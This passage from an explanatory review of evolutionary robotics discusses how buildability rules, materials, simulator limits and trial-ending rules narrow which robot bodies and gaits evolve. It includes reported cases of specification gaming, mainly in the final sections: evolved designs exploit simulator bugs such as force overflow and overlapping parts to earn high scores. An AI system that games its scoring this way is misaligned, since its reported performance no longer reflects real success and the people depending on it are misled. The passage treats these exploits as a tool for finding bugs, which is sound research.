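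The overlap test is also stricter than assembly requires. A person can turn the joints before bolting modules together, so some of the rejected bodies could be built in a folded pose. Yu and colleagues already sampled 4,096 random poses for each design to choose its starting position. If they had kept every design with at least one overlap-free pose in that sample, they would have rejected fewer bodies.

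Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, use a more permissive test of this kind for robot hands. Their program discards a design only if its search finds no joint angles that bring the hand close to an object without self-collision. Another step can keep a body but restrict its movement. This step swings each joint through its range, trims away material that would collide, and stops before a segment loses too much material. The range cleared by then becomes the joint's limit.

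The restriction on silicone muscles means some movements require more muscles, but it doesn't rule them out. A muscle that can both swell and shrink can bend a body both ways from one side. If the muscle can only swell, the body needs a second one on the other side.

Some rules exclude body plans that the available printer could easily make. *Text2Robot* (2024), a system that designs walking robots from text descriptions, gives every robot four legs with two joints each, an assumption inspired by four-legged animals. *Pāņini* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) generates bodies with two to eight legs, but all the legs on a robot have the same number and size of segments. This excludes robots with long hind legs for pushing and short front legs for steering.

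### The gaits of soft voxel robots

The simulated soft robots of Cheney and colleagues give an idea of what freer parts allow. Besides the bouncing Jitter described earlier, the team named five common gaits:

- The L-Walker has a blocky, L-shaped body that pivots at the bend.
- The Incher arches its back to draw its hind leg forward, then flattens out to reach ahead with its front legs.
- The Push-Pull shoves with a large hind leg, then twists or tips its head or front limb to pull itself along.
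- The Jumper springs up from an upright position and controls its fall so that it lands farther forward.
- The Wings robot brings two arms in front of itself, then sweeps them down and out to the sides.

A few robots trotted, galloped on stiffened legs, or pulled themselves along with a trunk.

The team also repeated evolution with fewer materials. With only one kind of muscle, the robots could do little more than jump or bounce. Adding soft passive tissue produced more complex jumping and the L-Walker. Most of the other gaits became possible only with a second kind of muscle that expanded while the first contracted. Each of these two additions significantly increased the distance travelled. Stiff tissue allowed a few more gaits, such as the gallop, but did not significantly change the distance.

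A single changing air pressure drove all the active parts of both the foam robot and the silicone-cube kit, so each had the equivalent of one muscle. That rules out most of the gaits that depend on two alternating muscles. A second air supply would solve this, and the soft crawlers of Schaff and colleagues had three. But no one seems to have demonstrated a way to run two supplies through a freely evolved body of up to 1,000 cubes. At the silicone kit's cost of about $12 for up to eight cubes, the materials for all 1,000 cubes would cost at least $1,500, excluding labour.

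A coarser grid may not make robots much slower. Cheney and colleagues evolved robots on grids 5, 10 and 20 cells wide and found that they performed roughly the same, although a rigorous comparison would have taken too much computation. They did not test a grid two cells wide, where every limb is half as thick as the widest possible body.

The stiffness of the available material also affects how robots move. *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (2017) compares five levels of stiffness in simulation. The softest robots collapsed under their own weight, and the next softest crawled or inched. Robots of medium stiffness bounced and ran, while the two stiffest groups stood upright and walked. A kit with only one soft material may therefore exclude upright walking, even if its cubes can form legs, as the cubes did in the 140-cube silicone robot.

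### Robots with internal skeletons

Animals combine soft tissue with bones that turn at joints. In Cheney and colleagues' robots, the stiff material was only about ten times stiffer than the soft tissue, whereas animal bone is about ten million times stiffer than fat. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (Li, Kong and Kriegman, 2024) reports that making the simulated bone stiffer stopped the muscles from bending the body, because the body had no joints.

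Li and colleagues simulated rigid bones of any shape, connected by powered hinges and covered in soft tissue. Each body occupied a grid of 64 by 64 by 64 voxels. On flat ground, evolution produced fast snakes with two joints. When the team rewarded robots for keeping their bodies off the floor, legged walkers evolved instead. On ground with regular potholes, robots evolved broad feet that pushed and pulled against the walls of the holes.

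In 2024, none of these robots existed outside the simulator. Li and colleagues wrote that 3D-printed bodies with skeletons could flex their muscles but could not yet travel. Guo, Li and colleagues later built a three-legged robot that had evolved in the same design space (*Creating manufacturable blueprints for coarse-grained virtual robots*, 2026).

Their program first turns the bones and soft tissue into printable shapes. It then looks for a position along each joint where a motor mount can attach firmly to both bones, makes room for the battery and controller, and cuts tunnels for the wires. The team printed the bones in hard plastic and the skin in flexible plastic, with a sparse interior to keep it soft. The robot moves by rocking back and forth on its one hind limb while its two front limbs take turns touching the ground. It walked with a controller trained only in simulation. Guo and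 colleagues report that its gait and speed resembled the simulated ones, but do not quantify the similarity.

This means at least one freeform skeleton can now be built. But the physical robot sensed only its tilt, its rotation and the state of its motors, while the simulated controller received the position, speed and strain of the soft tissue throughout the body. The snakes and the broad-footed pothole robots have not been built, although the program might be able to produce blueprints for them.

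### Losses from the simulator and the score

Limits in the simulators, rather than in fabrication, ruled out other ways of moving. Golem's robots could not jump because its simulator did not model momentum. The skeletal robots could not evolve claws, horns or shells because their simulator did not model collisions between rigid parts, and they could not swim because it did not model fluids. A printer can easily make a plastic claw, so changing the buildability rule would not have removed these limits.

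The rule for ending a trial can also remove a gait. Yu and colleagues stopped a metamachine's walking trial when the robot fell over, which discourages tumbling. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) compares such training rules on 100 simulated robots with 5 to 15 powered joints, learning to walk on flat ground. Ending trials at a fall keeps training close to standing poses. Without that rule, the controller also has to learn what to do after a fall, and different bodies can perform best.

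A fall rule that ends each trial when the robot turns over might miss some ways of walking. In an example collected by Lehman and colleagues, Antoine Cully and colleagues used evolution to find gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, sorted by how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no robot could walk with all six feet in the air, but evolution produced one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The fall rule would have ended that trial before the robot took a step.

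### Better parts allow more gaits

Buildable robots can still move in unusual ways. The three-module metamachine lurches forward like a seal, and the best soft crawler rolls to one side. Lehman and colleagues describe physical two-wheeled robots, evolved by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, that approached a light by spinning in loops or driving backwards. Spinning kept working at high motor speeds and tolerated differences between individual robots better than the standard method, even though it looked inefficient.

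Yu and colleagues argue that earlier robots made from cubic modules could manage only slow, careful gaits indoors. Weak connectors were one likely obstacle, which their own design removed. A metamachine's bolted dock withstands 150 newton-metres of torque, 12.5 times the motor's peak of 12. In EMERGE, the magnets gave way at about two-thirds of the torque its motor could produce. A fast gait that would pull an EMERGE robot apart may therefore be usable with bolts, although the two robots differ so much in size that connector strength alone can't explain the difference in how they move.

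Springs can widen the range further. Xiong, Su and Lipson (2022), in *Fast Untethered Soft Robotic Crawler with Elastic Instability*, built a robot around a strip of plastic held under stress, like a hair clip. The strip serves as chassis, spine and force amplifier. With a single actuator, the robot gallops at 313 mm per second, or 1.56 body lengths per second. This shows that robots built from a kit containing such a strip could gallop, but people designed this one by hand, so it does not show that evolution would find the gait.

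In *Make it Walk* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues added one custom part to standard LEGO legs, a pair of non-round 3D-printed gears. The shape of the gears changes the path of the foot, so a leg with one motor can follow many paths. Earlier LEGO walkers mostly had one fixed gait.

Their design method still requires at least three feet on the ground at all times, which excludes trotting and jumping. Each foot of a four-legged walker must spend at least three-quarters of the cycle on the ground, leaving at most a quarter to swing forwards. Relative to the body, the foot must therefore swing forwards at least three times as fast as it pushes back. In a trot, the push and the swing can last equally long. If the swing speed limits the robot, a trot could be up to three times as fast.

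Better parts also allow faster motion, which is harder to simulate. A kit that makes galloping possible may therefore allow new gaits that exploit errors in the simulator.

### Why nobody can total the losses

Comparing the winners of evolution runs with and without a rule can overstate how much the rule reduces performance, because the unrestricted winner may be exploiting flaws in the simulator. In the four-body example, the unrestricted winner beats the buildable winner by 10 points in simulation but would trail it by 5 points in reality.

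Researchers can check some of these cases without building anything. A stationary floor cannot supply net energy, so a program could add up the work done at every contact and flag any robot that gains net energy from the floor. This could show whether the Jitter gait is an exploit or an ordinary bounce. The test would miss a foot with too much grip, because holding a foot in place adds no energy.

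A gait can also fail to evolve even when the materials allow it. The gaits Jitter, Jumper and Wings evolved only when Cheney and colleagues penalized robots for some feature of their bodies, such as the amount of muscle. None of the three appeared in the runs without a penalty, although the same materials were available. Anyone who looked only at those runs might wrongly conclude that the materials did not allow these gaits.

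Researchers rarely find out how the bodies they reject would have moved. Debnath and Roy Choudhury check each body's reach, ground clearance, mass, area of support and spacing between feet before simulating it, and only about 7% of random bodies pass. The checks are mostly design requirements, and failing them does not reliably predict that a simulation will break down. Simulating a sample of the rejected bodies would be an easy way to get a first estimate of which ways of moving the checks exclude.

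In the blueprint study, 67% of 1,000 random skeletal bodies passed every stage. Most of those that failed had too little room for the electronics, and others had nowhere to attach a motor. These failures are specific to one set of components, so a smaller battery or motor would presumably let more bodies pass, but nobody knows whether any of the additional bodies would walk better than the ones that already passed.

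The closest physical measurement of how much performance is lost by using standard parts comes from robot hands. Guo, Zhang and colleagues evolved hands without assuming a palm or fingers, and compared one with the best modular hand from a study by Fay and colleagues, which used the same actuators. The freeform hand rotated unfamiliar objects at an average of 1.39 radians per second, nearly twice the modular hand's 0.74.

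In simulation, the difference was much smaller, 3.66 against 3.3 radians per second. The freeform hand kept 38% of its simulated speed in reality and the modular hand kept 22%, so restricting the body did not improve transfer here. The comparison is rough, because separate teams trained and tested the hands, and the modular hand's simulated controller had information about the object that a physical controller would lack. A hand bolted in place also avoids most of the problems of walking. The freeform hands were themselves limited to one printed plastic, servomotors in the joints and at most five appendages.

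By contrast, the passive edge around the silicone robot designed by Matthews and colleagues did not reduce its simulated speed. A buildability rule can therefore reduce performance very little or quite a lot, depending on whether the best designs need what the rule removes.

### Exploits as a way to find bugs

An exploit is useless as a robot, but it can be a good test of a simulator. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging". In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which counted as a gentle landing. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, and that work later helped found the field of search-based software engineering.

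A rule that rejects unbuildable bodies can hide a bug without fixing it. The ARE viability test rejects robots with overlapping organs, so evolution restricted by that test would not have exposed the bug that rewarded the overlap. If the same bug gives buildable robots a smaller advantage, the team may notice it only when a physical robot performs badly.

Researchers can still find some bugs under body rules, because some buildable bodies, such as the vibrating voxel robots, expose them too. But under a strict rule, they lose the chance to find bugs that show up clearly only in forbidden bodies.

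A team that restricts its search to buildable bodies can still look for simulator bugs by running a second, unrestricted search whose winners it never intends to build. This takes computing time, and someone has to watch the winners and work out why they score so well. Some of the bugs will also be irrelevant to robots the team can make. Rescoring a sample of buildable bodies after each fix would show which bugs had been distorting their scores.
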